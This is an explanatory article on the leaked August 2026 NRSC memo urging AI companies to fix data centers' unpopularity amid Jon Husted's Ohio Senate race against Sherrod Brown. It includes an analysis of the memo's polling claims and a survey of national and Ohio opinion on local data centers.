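# The leaked Republican Senate committee memo on data centers, August 2026

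## The committee, the Ohio seat and the week of the memo

On 18 August 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, addressed a one-page memo titled "Ohio Data Center Risk" to artificial intelligence companies. The committee warned that the unpopularity of data centers, which house the servers AI runs on, was badly hurting Senator Jon Husted's campaign in Ohio, and that the companies had to improve public opinion of the centers. The news site Axios obtained the memo and reported on it the next day. Husted's Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, won the election on 3 November.

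Leaders of both parties had spent years courting data center projects, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). So when the Republicans' own campaign arm warned that data centers had become a political danger to a sitting senator, it was news well outside Ohio.

### The NRSC, its leaders and its money

Each major American party has a national committee and a campaign committee for each chamber of Congress. The NRSC is the Republican committee for the Senate, and the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee is its counterpart. Both are chaired by sitting senators, but neither is part of the government.

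Republican senators elect the NRSC's chair, according to Semafor's *Moreno moves to lock down the Senate GOP campaign chief race*. For the 2026 elections they chose Tim Scott of South Carolina, who ran unopposed. The Hill's *Tim Scott takes over as NRSC chair for 2026 cycle* reports that he succeeded Steve Daines of Montana. Scott's executive director was Jennifer DeCasper, a longtime aide who had run his short presidential campaign. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other senator, who had beaten Brown in 2024, was a vice chair and wanted to chair the committee next.

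The committee also had Republican critics. Earlier in the campaign, NOTUS's *Republicans Say the NRSC Isn't Taking the Midterms Seriously* drew on interviews with more than a dozen Senate aides, strategists and others who knew the committee. They described dysfunction, and most of their complaints were about Scott and DeCasper. Moreno and three former executive directors, one of whom cited record fundraising, defended the pair. The complaints were anonymous and did not concern data centers. Still, leaders facing such criticism have some reason to blame a shaky seat on something outside their control, and it is fair to keep that in mind when reading what they wrote about Ohio.

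The NRSC raised $88.1 million in 2025, spent $71.4 million and ended the year with $19.4 million in cash, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Statistical Summary of 12-Month Campaign Activity of the 2025-2026 Election Cycle* (2026). Fundraising then picked up, and in March 2026 alone the committee took in about $15.6 million. It held $43 million, compared with $36.5 million for the Senate Democrats' committee. Both March comparisons come from the Washington Examiner's *Which party is ahead in the midterm elections fundraising game?*.

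Most of this kind of money comes from individuals. In 2025 they gave $220.3 million to the ordinary accounts of all Republican party committees combined. Political action committees (PACs), which a company or union can set up to collect donations, and other political committees gave a total of $27.5 million. The Washington Examiner's *NRSC clears $26M debt, funnels $1.1M to GOP Senate incumbents* quoted an NRSC spokesperson as saying that 99% of the contributions it received in the first part of 2025 were under $200. That percentage is based on the number of gifts, and a few hundred large checks can add up to more than many thousands of small ones.

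Under the FEC's *Contribution limits for party committees*, one person could give a national party committee such as the NRSC up to $44,300 a year in 2025 and 2026, and a typical PAC could give up to $15,000. Both could give more to separate accounts for headquarters buildings and legal costs. The schedule has no category for donations from a company's own treasury, but companies can give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, which may spend any amount but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. By the May primary, the Senate Leadership Fund, the Republican super PAC for Senate races, had pledged $79 million to defend Husted, according to PBS NewsHour's *Live Results* (2026), nearly as much as the NRSC had raised nationwide in 2025.

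Until shortly before the memo, federal law capped what a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates. The NRSC, with Vance among its fellow plaintiffs, challenged the cap in court in 2022, and on 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the limits violated the First Amendment (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). By August the committee could plan and pay for advertising together with Husted's campaign, limited only by what it could raise. Even with that new freedom, it told the AI companies that the problem was beyond a party committee's power to fix.

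### Data centers, and why Ohio had so many

A data center houses computer servers, often thousands of them, and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. AI companies need data centers to train models, which is the long computation that turns data into a working model, and to run the finished models each time somebody uses them. The largest sites, which the industry calls hyperscale, can draw as much power as a city. They also need a great deal of land and often water for cooling, but employ few permanent workers for their size, as ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026) explains. By August 2026 the United States had more than 4,000 operating data centers and over 3,000 more proposed or in progress, according to Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies*.

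Ohio had more than 200 data centers. ABC News, citing the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, ranked the state fifth in the country. Downs (2026), in *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, ranked it sixth and added that perhaps 80 more were coming by 2030. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the data center developers Vantage and QTS had projects there.

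Ohio attracted data centers partly by exempting the equipment that qualifying centers buy from its sales tax. Because a data center is mostly expensive equipment, the saving is large. The exemption was worth $554 million in 2024 and nearly $1.6 billion in 2025, according to 560 The Answer's *Ohio suspends data center tax break as tech firms face pressure*. Over the same two years the state attracted roughly $37 billion in investment related to data centers, though it is hard to know how much would have come without the exemption. When Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, paused new exemptions in May 2026, business groups and labor unions warned that Ohio could lose projects to other states, but both had an interest in keeping the construction going.

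Sites with existing power lines also mattered, because a developer that can connect to them can open years before one that has to wait for new lines. Southern Ohio had one such site, a retired uranium enrichment plant, which was in the news the day before the memo.

Data centers had long been uncontroversial in Ohio, according to WYSU's *Ohio's US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026). Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor, was one of the officials who courted the industry during that time.

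### Vance's seat

JD Vance won a six-year term in the Senate seat in 2022 and gave it up to become vice president. DeWine appointed Husted to replace him in January 2025. The appointment did not cover the rest of the term, so Ohio held a special election on 3 November 2026 for the last two years, which run to January 2029. The winner has to run again in 2028 to stay longer.

Husted was the front-runner to succeed DeWine as governor when the Senate vacancy opened, and he gave up that race to take the appointment. The biotech entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy then entered the governor's race and won the Republican nomination. "It's been a challenge, admittedly," Husted said of the new job in an interview for *Ohio's 2026 US Senate race* (Donaldson, 2026). He had spent nearly his whole career in state politics, as speaker of the Ohio House, state senator, secretary of state and then lieutenant governor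 under DeWine. He wanted voters to see him as the "Ohio guy" in the race and Brown as the "D.C. guy". That pitch suited his record, but it also invited scrutiny of his work in Columbus, the state capital, which included recruiting data centers.

Brown had been in politics even longer. He served in the Ohio House, as secretary of state (an office both men have held) and in the US House before winning a Senate seat in 2006. He held it for three terms and built his reputation on labor, manufacturing and his constant use of the phrase "dignity of work". In 2024 he lost to Moreno by 50.1% to 46.5%. He announced in August 2025 that he would run again, after Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, recruited him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ohio Senate race set with Sherrod Brown comeback bid against Jon Husted* (2026). On 5 May 2026 Husted won the Republican nomination unopposed,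 and Brown easily beat his primary opponent to win the Democratic nomination.

Democrats wanted Brown back in large part because of how close he came in 2024. Donald Trump carried Ohio that year by 11.2 points, up from about 8 in 2016 and 2020, while Brown lost by 3.6, more than seven points closer than his party's presidential candidate. If he could outperform the state's Republican lean by about as much again, a fairly modest shift in opinion against the Republicans would be enough to elect him.

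Republicans held the Senate by 53 seats to 47. Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to take control, because a gain of three would have left the chamber at 50 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking ties. They had few easy targets and had to look to states that usually vote Republican, including Ohio, where Vance's former seat was up for election. Advertising in the Ohio race eventually passed $500 million, according to a *Columbus Dispatch* figure cited in Stevenson (2026), *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances*.

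### The week of 17 August

By mid-August Brown had spent millions of dollars on summer ads that called Husted the face of data centers in Ohio. A Fox News poll from the week before the memo had Brown ahead by 8 points. According to the memo, the NRSC's private polling showed a dead heat.

On Monday 17 August, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at a campus on the site of the old enrichment plant in Pike County, southern Ohio. The US Department of Energy had presented the project at its groundbreaking on 20 March (Newsday, 2026). Under the August announcement, Nvidia became the exclusive chip supplier, and it promised to invest $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy, in the two companies' joint release (SB Energy, 2026). The timing was bad for a campaign trying to keep data centers out of the conversation. That same Monday, WYSU reported that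 both Senate candidates had changed their positions on the subject.

The memo is dated Tuesday, 18 August, a day after the Pike County news. Nobody has shown that the news prompted the memo, and Brown's advertisements had already been running for weeks. Also on Tuesday, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who had earlier embraced data centers, signed an executive order restricting their development.

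Axios published its story on Wednesday 19 August. ABC News also obtained the memo and reported on it that evening. In statements to Downs the same day, Husted's spokeswoman pointed to his bill to make data center companies pay for the power they use, while Brown's campaign manager accused Husted of begging corporate friends to rescue him. A spokesman for the Ohio Democratic Party said voters would hold Husted accountable for higher utility bills. At a cryptocurrency event at the White House, President Trump urged local leaders to welcome data centers and conceded that they could use "a little public relations help". It is unclear whether he had seen the memo.

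WCPO's *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried about Ohio's U.S. Senate race* (2026) reported that by Thursday 20 August Democrats were using the leak to raise money. DeWine defended the centers as valuable to the state's economy and said that people who complain about them often use them every day without realizing it. Brown returned to the subject of tax breaks and utility rates. The NRSC did not respond to WCPO's request for comment, and neither did Husted's team, which had been willing to talk the day before. Outside Ohio, Axios described candidates of both parties hurrying to distance themselves from data center projects. Northeastern University's *Republicans turn on data centers after GOP warns of election risk* reported that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, publicized his earlier order pausing projects seeking to connect to the state's power grid.

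## What the memo says and what it asks for

Axios described the memo's recipients as top AI companies, and ABC News described them as AI companies operating in Ohio. Neither outlet named the companies. NPR and the news site Signal Ohio also obtained the memo. *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Begging AI Companies to Fix Public Hatred* (Zhang, 2026) linked to a copy on DocumentCloud, a website where journalists post source documents. The outlets quoted different passages, but the wording matches where their quotations overlap.

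Assembled from those passages, the committee's argument goes like this:

1. The race between Husted and Brown is a "dead heat".
2. Data centers are the "new ingredient" in it, and the new problem.
3. Brown has run three television ads about them, at more than 6,000 rating points, and the ads work better than the usual attacks.
4. No campaign or party committee can repair the "toxic brand" of a whole industry.
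5. The companies that want to build data centers therefore have to show Ohioans who benefits, who pays and why a community should want one.
6. If they fail and Husted loses, politicians across the country will keep away from data centers.

The NRSC relied on its own polls for its claims about the tie and the power of Brown's ads. It cited no evidence for its claim that a party cannot repair an industry's reputation.

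### The tie and the "new ingredient"

The request made most sense if the race was close. If Husted trailed badly, the companies' spending to improve the reputation of data centers would not save him, and if he led comfortably, he would not need it. The "dead heat" came from the committee's private polling, while Fox News had Brown 8 points ahead. Private polls can be good, since parties use them to decide where to spend, but a party also chooses which results to share and with whom.

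The published passages don't give the sample size, the interview dates or the two candidates' percentages for the tie. The NRSC had included figures in an earlier memo on the Texas Republican primary, where it backed Senator John Cornyn against Ken Paxton. The Washington Examiner's *NRSC memo urges GOP to unite behind Cornyn in Texas Senate primary* reported that Cornyn led by 48% to 38% after voters heard about his conservative record and Paxton's legal and personal controversies. Paxton still became the nominee. Even when the figures are published, a poll taken after voters are given such information is a poor forecast, because most voters never hear it as neatly as a pollster presents it.

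The issue was indeed new to the race. Signal Ohio's *Data centers are animating Ohio politics* reports that Brown began his attacks in July, after some reluctance because unions that represent construction workers support the centers. The committee wrote that "Brown is using it because it works." That claim is thin, since campaigns pay for plenty of ads that don't work, but Brown's reluctance makes it slightly more credible. A Democrat who risks annoying those unions has probably seen research of his own that favors the attack.

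### Sixty showings per viewer

Gizmodo's *Republicans Turn to Elon Musk and AI Super PACs for a Bailout* quotes the committee as writing that Brown had put three ads on the air and spent millions, "to the tune of more than 6,000 points on television".

One rating point equals a single showing to 1% of the target audience. Campaigns add up the ratings of all the slots they buy, so the total can run far above 100:

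rating points = percentage of the audience reached × average showings per person reached

Dividing 6,000 by 100 gives an average of 60 showings per audience member, or about 20 of each ad if Brown divided the airtime evenly. Heavy television viewers saw the ads far more often than light viewers did. If the ads reached 80% of the audience, for example, those viewers saw them an average of 75 times.

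The committee called this "more than a month's worth of messaging". It may have meant that the ads had run for over a month, or that Brown had bought more airtime than a campaign normally uses in a month. If he spread the ads over five weeks, the average viewer saw them about 12 times a week.

This assumes 6,000 is a statewide average, which is the usual meaning. If the committee instead added up the points Brown bought in each of Ohio's television markets, the number of showings per viewer was several times lower.

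MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) includes NPR's analysis of data from the advertising tracker AdImpact. Ads mentioning data centers cost about $5.3 million across all U.S. Senate races from January to August. By that count, Brown's "millions" came to about $5.3 million at most.

Rating points measure how much advertising a campaign buys, not whether it persuades anyone. As evidence of persuasion, the committee cited its polling, which it said showed Brown's message to be "significantly more effective than traditional messaging". The published passages do not identify the traditional messages or describe how the pollsters compared them. One common method is to ask people how they would vote before and after reading them an attack, and count how many change their answer. If the NRSC did that, it learned how voters react when they listen closely to the charge, perhaps without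 hearing Husted's reply, whereas voters at home see ads from both sides and ignore many of them.

The committee attributed the effect to the ads' introducing "new information on a highly relevant, emerging topic". This is plausible, because Ohioans had heard for decades that politicians had raised their taxes, but few probably knew which officials had recruited data centers. But the information would no longer be new to someone who had seen the ads 60 times. If the ads worked because they were new, their effect should have been fading by the fall, unless the first impression lasted. The committee expected the issue to "continue to dominate this race" until the companies acted.

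### The anchor around Husted's neck

In the memo's most quoted line, the committee ranked data centers above everything else in the race and called them "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Some coverage changed this slightly. In the subheading of Zhang's article, for instance, the anchor is "supporting data centers" rather than the data centers themselves.

The difference affects who has to act. If Husted's support for data centers was hurting him, he could try to fix that by changing his position, and in July he had introduced a bill to make the companies pay for their power. If the data centers themselves were hurting him, changing his position would not help, and only the companies that build them could. The committee's wording therefore supports its request. Desjardins and Anderson, in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, interpreted the "toxic brand" line in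 much the same way, as the party saying that its candidates were not to blame and that the technology companies had to change the message.

That leaves out Husted's own record, which the attack also relied on. Data centers were unpopular in many states, but Brown could call Husted their "face" because Husted had helped bring them to Ohio as lieutenant governor. A Republican senator without that record would have been a harder target, however unpopular the industry was.

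The ranking also goes beyond the evidence the committee offered for it. To show that data centers hurt Husted "more than any other thing", the committee would have had to compare them with everything else hurting Republicans in 2026, including a president whose approval had fallen to 33% in Reuters polling, as Gizmodo noted. A message test cannot make that comparison. It may show that one attack moves more voters than another, but voters who dislike the president have already taken that into account before the pollster reads them anything. Their discontent can lose a candidate many more votes than an ad does without appearing in the results.

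### What the committee wanted from the companies

The committee wrote that the companies "have to fix how Ohioans see them" and that they needed to explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one".

Some of this is ordinary publicity, such as advertising the construction jobs at a site or the taxes a company pays to a school district. The question of who pays is harder because the answer depends on what the company does. A company can advertise that it covers the full cost of its power and grid connection only if it does so, and otherwise it has to change its contracts first. The committee wrote about brands and perceptions, but at least one of its three questions was about companies' conduct.

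The published passages set no budget, name no company and do not specify television, mail or town hall meetings. The Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* (2026) described the committee as urging developers to spend money, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, called the memo a plea for the industry to finance an advertising campaign. Both are interpretations, though reasonable ones. The deadline was clearer, as the companies had 11 weeks from the date of the memo to election day to change their industry's reputation.

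The committee gave them some reason to think it possible. Zhang quotes it as saying that Americans were "still making up their minds" about data centers. Yet the committee also reported that 7 in 10 Americans opposed AI data centers, according to an article summary in Ground News' *Leaked GOP memo*. Both could be true if the opposition was widespread but not firm, and there was some evidence for this. In the spring, Gallup found 71% against building the centers in their own area. In June, the consulting firm Milltown Partners found 38% in favor of one near their home and 34% against, as reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). People with settled views do not usually answer such similar questions so differently.

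### The warning to the industry

The committee worded its warning in several ways, with different conditions. In one version, Husted loses "and data centers get the blame", after which politicians "will not go near the next one". This requires only that politicians believe data centers cost him the seat, even if they did not. The memo's closing line, which Signal Ohio quotes, sets a stricter condition, that Husted loses "because of data centers".

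Elsewhere the committee gave warnings that did not depend on Husted losing. It wrote that if the issue was "still this potent in November", officials everywhere would treat Ohio as a reason to work against data centers. That condition could be met even if Husted won narrowly. The committee also warned that unless perceptions changed "quickly", the campaign against data centers would "expand far beyond Ohio", whatever happened in November.

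The version about blame is the shrewdest. Politicians often settle on an explanation for a defeat within days, before anyone has studied the votes, and act on it. The leak made them more likely to settle on this one, because the Republican committee's own diagnosis was public before any votes came in.

The issue had already begun to spread beyond Ohio. Georgia's race for governor had $12.8 million in ads mentioning data centers, more than any other contest in NPR's analysis. Six of the nine ads there attacked Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones, a Republican who lost his party's runoff in June, two months before the NRSC wrote to the companies.

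### The poll question about China

The committee described one poll result in enough detail to examine. "By overwhelming margins", it wrote, Americans preferred a certain kind of Republican candidate to a certain kind of Democrat. Downs and the Washington Examiner both quote the description in full. The two candidates differed as follows:

| | The Republican | The Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| Where companies may build | Only where residents approve in a local vote | Nowhere |
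| Who pays for power, water and other utilities | The data centers | Not mentioned |
| Effect on the AI race with China | Not mentioned | America loses |

Respondents had to judge all of this, and the party labels, with a single answer. They might have picked the Republican out of party loyalty, to keep electric bills down, or out of fear of China. Some who wanted no data center nearby might also have picked the Republican, expecting their neighbors to vote it down. The total doesn't show how many people had each reason. A pollster could measure the effect of the words about China by reading the question without them to a random half of the sample and comparing the two halves' answers. The published passages mention no such test.

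The China clause is the worst part of the question. The pollsters presented defeat as a certain result of the Democrat's policy and gave respondents no way to express doubt about this. They mentioned no drawback to the Republican's policy, although local votes would stop some projects too. The same question could easily be written the other way around, with a Democrat who wants local votes and wants companies to pay for their own power against a Republican who would let companies build anywhere and send the bill to ratepayers. The Democrat would probably win by overwhelming margins.

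Milltown Partners asked a plainer question in June and found 49% in favor of a moratorium on new data centers and 16% against. A moratorium is temporary, so people could support one and still reject a permanent ban. But the result is very different from the public mood that the committee described to the companies, and Milltown, which advises leading AI labs, had no obvious motive to exaggerate opposition to data centers.

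The question also fits Ohio badly because Brown was not proposing to stop all construction. Signal Ohio reported that he had supported a data center project in the Columbus area in 2015. Speaking to WCPO about the memo, he objected to "over-the-top tax breaks" and higher electric rates. His spokesperson told Downs that Ohioans should get to decide whether companies build data centers in their community. Husted's spokeswoman called data centers "a local decision" and cited his bill on power costs. On local control and on who should pay, both candidates stood close to the Republican in the poll question. A voter's answer is therefore very weak evidence of how that voter would choose between Husted and Brown.

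Positions on data centers did not follow party lines in other races either. In Michigan, William Lawrence, a Democratic House candidate, supported a moratorium, and Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee, supported a one-year moratorium. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican nominee for governor of Ohio, had promised to halt approvals of new projects until his data center legislation took effect.

Part of the finding may still hold. A Republican operative told NPR, on condition of anonymity, that the most popular answer the party had seen was to allow data centers "as long as they pay for their own energy". That answer keeps only one item from the bundle and leaves out the ban and China, though the operative gave no figures. The position that the committee praised would require companies to pay for their own utilities and let residents veto their projects. Some residents were eager to do so.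 In Ashville, south of Columbus, a case before the Ohio Supreme Court sought to force a public vote on a data center.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo. If voters overwhelmingly preferred a Republican who supported local control and data centers paying for their own power, Husted should have been doing well, since he said he supported both. The committee itself said he was only tied. Voters may not have believed him, given his record, or the overwhelming margins may have come mostly from the ban and the China clause. Few voters may have known his position, since NPR found that he was airing no ads about data centers. His campaign and party would have had to tell them, and the committee had just said that neither could fix the problem.

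## Why most Americans opposed data centers near them by August 2026

In August 2025, a year before the NRSC wrote its memo, American voters were evenly split on data centers, with about 43% saying they would support a new one near where they lived and 42% saying they would oppose it. Heatmap Pro, a research service of the climate news site Heatmap, repeated the question three times over the following year. Opposition reached 51% in February 2026. It reached 75% on 8–13 August, when the polling firm Embold Research polled 2,045 registered voters, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Common Dreams reports that 61% were strongly opposed.

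Public opinion seldom moves that far in a year. It could here partly because the subject was new to so many people. As late as June 2026, 23% of adults told Ipsos (2026) that they had heard nothing about the debates over data centers, and another 46% said they had heard only a little.

### What the pollsters asked

The committee's figure of 7 in 10 Americans against AI data centers matches the best-known poll on the subject, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. From 2 to 18 March, Gallup telephoned 1,000 adults and asked whether they favored or opposed building a data center in their area to support AI technology. 71% were opposed (48% strongly) and 27% were in favor, with a margin of error of 4 points (Gallup, 2026).

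Gallup took the wording of its data center question from one it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001, so the two results are easy to compare. More Americans opposed a data center in their area than a nuclear plant, which 53% opposed in the same survey. The highest opposition to a nuclear plant that Gallup has recorded is 63%.

Three other pollsters asked about local construction that summer. Ipsos polled for Reuters, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center published its results in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), and the University of Massachusetts Amherst's UMass Poll published its own in *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026).

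| Pollster | Interviews in 2026 | Sample | Against | For | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | 1,000 adults | 71% | 27% | Not offered |
| Ipsos | 3–8 June | 4,531 adults | 57% | 14% | 28% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| UMass Poll | August | 1,000 adults | 65% | 11% | 24% |

The apparent fall in opposition between March and June in the table reflects differences between the polls, not a real decline. Gallup offered only degrees of favor and opposition, while the other three let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center. Ipsos found 14 points less opposition than Gallup and 13 points less support, so a middle option seems to draw away about half of the supporters but only a fifth of the opponents. This comparison is rough because the surveys differ in other ways too, but it fits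 badly with the committee's hope that Americans were "still making up their minds". About a quarter of them were, while 40% or more in each of the four polls were strongly opposed.

The best evidence of a trend comes from pollsters who asked the same question twice, including Heatmap Pro and the Annenberg center. Annenberg found 49% opposed in February and March, and opposition rose 12 points in about four months. *The opposition to data centers* (2026), a set of slides from the polling firm Public First, describes a steep drop in support between January and July, particularly among Democrats, and calls the opposition uniquely American for now.

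The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) reported in June that companies had treated land, water and electricity as critical resources, but not public opinion. According to the project, support for a local data center had fallen over the previous six months from a little under half of the public to closer to 20%.

### Republicans were against them too

In the UMass poll, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. The poll sampled only a few hundred Republicans, so the true share of Republicans opposed could be slightly under half, but only 18% of those polled were in favor. Even among the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 42% were opposed and 25% were in favor. "We can't find a constituency that actually wants these data centers," said Raymond La Raja, one of the poll's directors.

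Republicans were much more divided over building data centers in the country as a whole than in their own communities. Ipsos found that 37% of them opposed building new data centers in the United States and 31% supported it, while 51% opposed building them in their own community and 21% supported it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) polled likely voters in Pennsylvania with the New York Times and Siena University the week of the memo. Just over half of the Republicans wanted the country to build data centers for AI, but six in 10 of all likely voters did not.

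About half of Republicans also told Ipsos that governments should not interfere with private businesses building data centers. This made the subject awkward for Republican candidates, who had to appeal both to these voters and to those who wanted no data center near them.

An Emerson College poll in April found that 55% of Ohio respondents opposed a data center near them and 27% were in favor, Pluribus News reported. By June, another poll had found that 71% of the state's voters supported a temporary ban, according to *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

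Few respondents had lived beside a data center. Only 23% of Americans thought there might be one near their home, including 8% who were sure of it, according to Fortune (2026). Yet the Pew Research Center estimated that about 38% lived within five miles of one. Five miles is a long way in a city, but evidently many people had a data center in their area and had never noticed it. Someone who favors construction could reasonably conclude that living near a data center is not as bad as people fear. That argument is stronger for noise than for electric bills, because a data center can affect the bills of people who live far from it.

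### The reasons people gave

Opponents who answered pollsters in their own words talked mostly about natural resources and the place where they live. In a follow-up web survey in April, Gallup found that half of opponents mentioned the centers' heavy use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned traffic, crowding or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills.

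The UMass team also asked respondents for their reasons and used AI software to sort the answers. Environmental damage and the use of natural resources came first at 28%, followed by land use and local disruption at 15%, distrust of AI and its industry at 13%, and bills and other costs at 10%. Some respondents feared harm to a whole region. Members of the team quote one in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026): "Draining our water reserves significantly with a data center would be catastrophic." Respondents also worried about the view and noise from next door and the loss of farmland and forests.

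Utility bills rank much higher among people's concerns when pollsters list the possible concerns for them. Ipsos found that 77% were concerned that "the electricity required to use AI" could make electricity more expensive. The question was about AI, but MPR News and others reported the result as concern about data centers, which is a fair inference. In May, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 people to choose from a list what they would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* reports that 59% chose energy or water prices and 50% chose environmental harm. Only 27% chose jobs for the community, and the same share chose tax revenue.

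Polls that list possible harms can also make every harm look like a serious worry. In July, Morning Consult polled 2,202 registered voters for an advocacy group about several possible harms from data centers, and ARI (2026) published the results. The share of respondents who were concerned ranged only from 73% for industrial noise to 77% for electricity bills. Such similar figures probably reflect a general dislike of data centers, and the small differences between them are weak evidence of which harm matters most.

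Cost of living was the most important factor in deciding how to vote for 49% of adults in Ipsos polling, far ahead of anything else. But when Ipsos asked which everyday expense Congress should put first, only 4% chose electricity, compared with 26% for health care and 21% for housing. Most people seem to have been ready to worry about electric bills when somebody brought them up, without ranking them high on their own. That makes the issue well suited to television ads, which can bring it up. These polling results don't show whether data centers actually raise bills.

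Opponents also objected to how companies and officials made their deals. In ARI's poll, 77% of voters worried about agreements reached without public input. The same share worried about taxpayer subsidies of unknown cost, and about electricity bills. Loren Smith, a 72-year-old retired Republican in South Bend, Indiana, counted data centers among his top three issues in the midterms. "Politicians are being very secretive about what they are offering," he told Reuters (2026), referring to tax breaks. Unlike the other complaints, this is one a company could address cheaply, by publishing the terms.

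*The People Have Spoken*, by the campaign group Food & Water Action, argues that the industry relies on people feeling that they have no choice. It cites a finding that 55% of people think companies will build data centers whatever the local community wants. Its counterexample is New Brunswick, New Jersey, where hundreds of residents came to a city council meeting and the council dropped data centers from a redevelopment plan and put a park back in.

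Jobs were the main attraction for supporters of data centers, 55% of whom mentioned them to Gallup. Opponents were less doubtful about the construction jobs than about how much would be left once the building was finished. Vivek Ramaswamy said that Ohioans complained to him about noise, pollution, higher electric bills and "the absence of clearly defined economic benefits" for families in the state. *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026) reports that Ramaswamy called data centers Ohioans' second-biggest concern, after property taxes.

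### Was it really about AI?

Many people who worked in politics thought that opposition to data centers reflected broader grievances. In a New York Times report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg called data centers "a physical manifestation" of people's problems with AI and the billionaires who build it. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) explains why people would direct their anger at them. Technology companies largely control how they release AI, and citizens have no obvious way to stop them, but data centers need local permits, and citizens can go to the meetings about them.

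Opponents' own statements give this view some support. In Verasight's survey, 44% said they would think about job losses from AI or automation, and 37% about AI changing society for the worse. In *Behind the data center backlash, anxiety about AI* (Bishop, 2026), opponents across New England said they did not trust the industry.

Polling mostly suggests that the link to AI explains little of the opposition to local data centers. In April, Change Research (2026) described data centers to some voters as powering technologies such as AI, and to others as places that store and process data, without mentioning AI. Mentioning AI raised opposition to data centers nationally from 51% to 55%, but made almost no difference to opposition to building one locally.

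The Annenberg center's results are even less consistent with the idea. While opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, the share of Americans expecting AI to harm the country did not grow. It was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference within the margin of error. Among heavy users of AI, 29% expected harm, compared with 54% of people who never used it. Yet 60% of heavy users opposed a data center in their area, nearly the same as the 64% of nonusers. Adults under 30 were the most opposed of any age group, at 70%.

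Many Americans already distrusted AI, with 68% saying the government had done too little to regulate it, and each newly proposed data center gave some of them a place to act on that distrust. That distrust may have contributed to the opposition, but it had stayed the same, so it cannot by itself explain why opposition to data centers rose so fast. The increase probably had more to do with the data centers themselves, which companies were proposing in more and more places.

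Most heavy users of AI did not want a data center nearby, even though they already knew that AI was useful. The companies that received the memo therefore probably could not overcome the opposition just by persuading people that AI was useful.

### A playground in Hilliard

A case in Ohio shows how opposition can start. In Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, broke ground on a data center site that stretches from a playground to near an elementary school. Annette Singh, whose child attends the school, used to watch deer come out of the trees and farmland beside the park. Her friend Annie Cannelongo could now hear the highway from her house. Both are full-time mothers, and by June both planned to vote in November with data centers as their top issue.

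Companies normally have their permits before they break ground, so residents who first notice a project at that stage have little left to contest locally. Singh instead collected signatures at her book club and around her neighborhood for a ballot initiative to ban data centers throughout Ohio, which the Washington Post called a long shot. Cannelongo did not work on the petition but supported other efforts. She had also concluded that big companies donate to both sides in politics, so hardly anyone can oppose them.

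Amazon responded that it had invested $70 billion in Ohio since 2016 and was committed to benefiting local communities. Even if that is true, the benefits are spread across a state of nearly 12 million people, while the lost trees were next to one playground. When the two women described what they had lost, neither mentioned the price of electricity. Singh, a 36-year-old political independent, said the project "taints" a great area, and an advertising campaign about who benefits from data centers would probably not have persuaded her.

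### How the issue reached the campaigns

Voters brought up data centers with candidates more often than the reverse. William Lawrence, who later won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan, told Keith that data centers "weren't on our radar" when he entered the race in August 2025. Companies then proposed four in his district, and voters kept raising the issue. Also in Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed held a rally outside the Saline Township site where OpenAI and Oracle had broken ground two months earlier. He narrowly won the Democratic nomination for the Senate in early August.

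In early June more than 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved what the Washington Post called the nation's first permanent ban on data centers. By then, according to Reuters, 14 states had considered or were considering a moratorium.

Opposing data centers did not guarantee a win. Francesca Hong, who wanted a full moratorium in Wisconsin, led in polls for the Democratic nomination for governor but narrowly lost to David Crowley, who preferred to let communities decide under certain restrictions. The two differed in many other ways, including that Hong is a democratic socialist, but a candidate evidently did not have to take the toughest position on data centers to win.

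By summer, many political ads on television mentioned data centers. NPR's analysis of AdImpact data in MPR News put spending on such ads at more than $45 million from January to August in races for governor, House and Senate. AdImpact counted only a handful of mentions in January, 62 in June, more than 110 in July and about 164 in August. These monthly figures must count some ads more than once, because the two parties ran only 194 different ads over the whole period.

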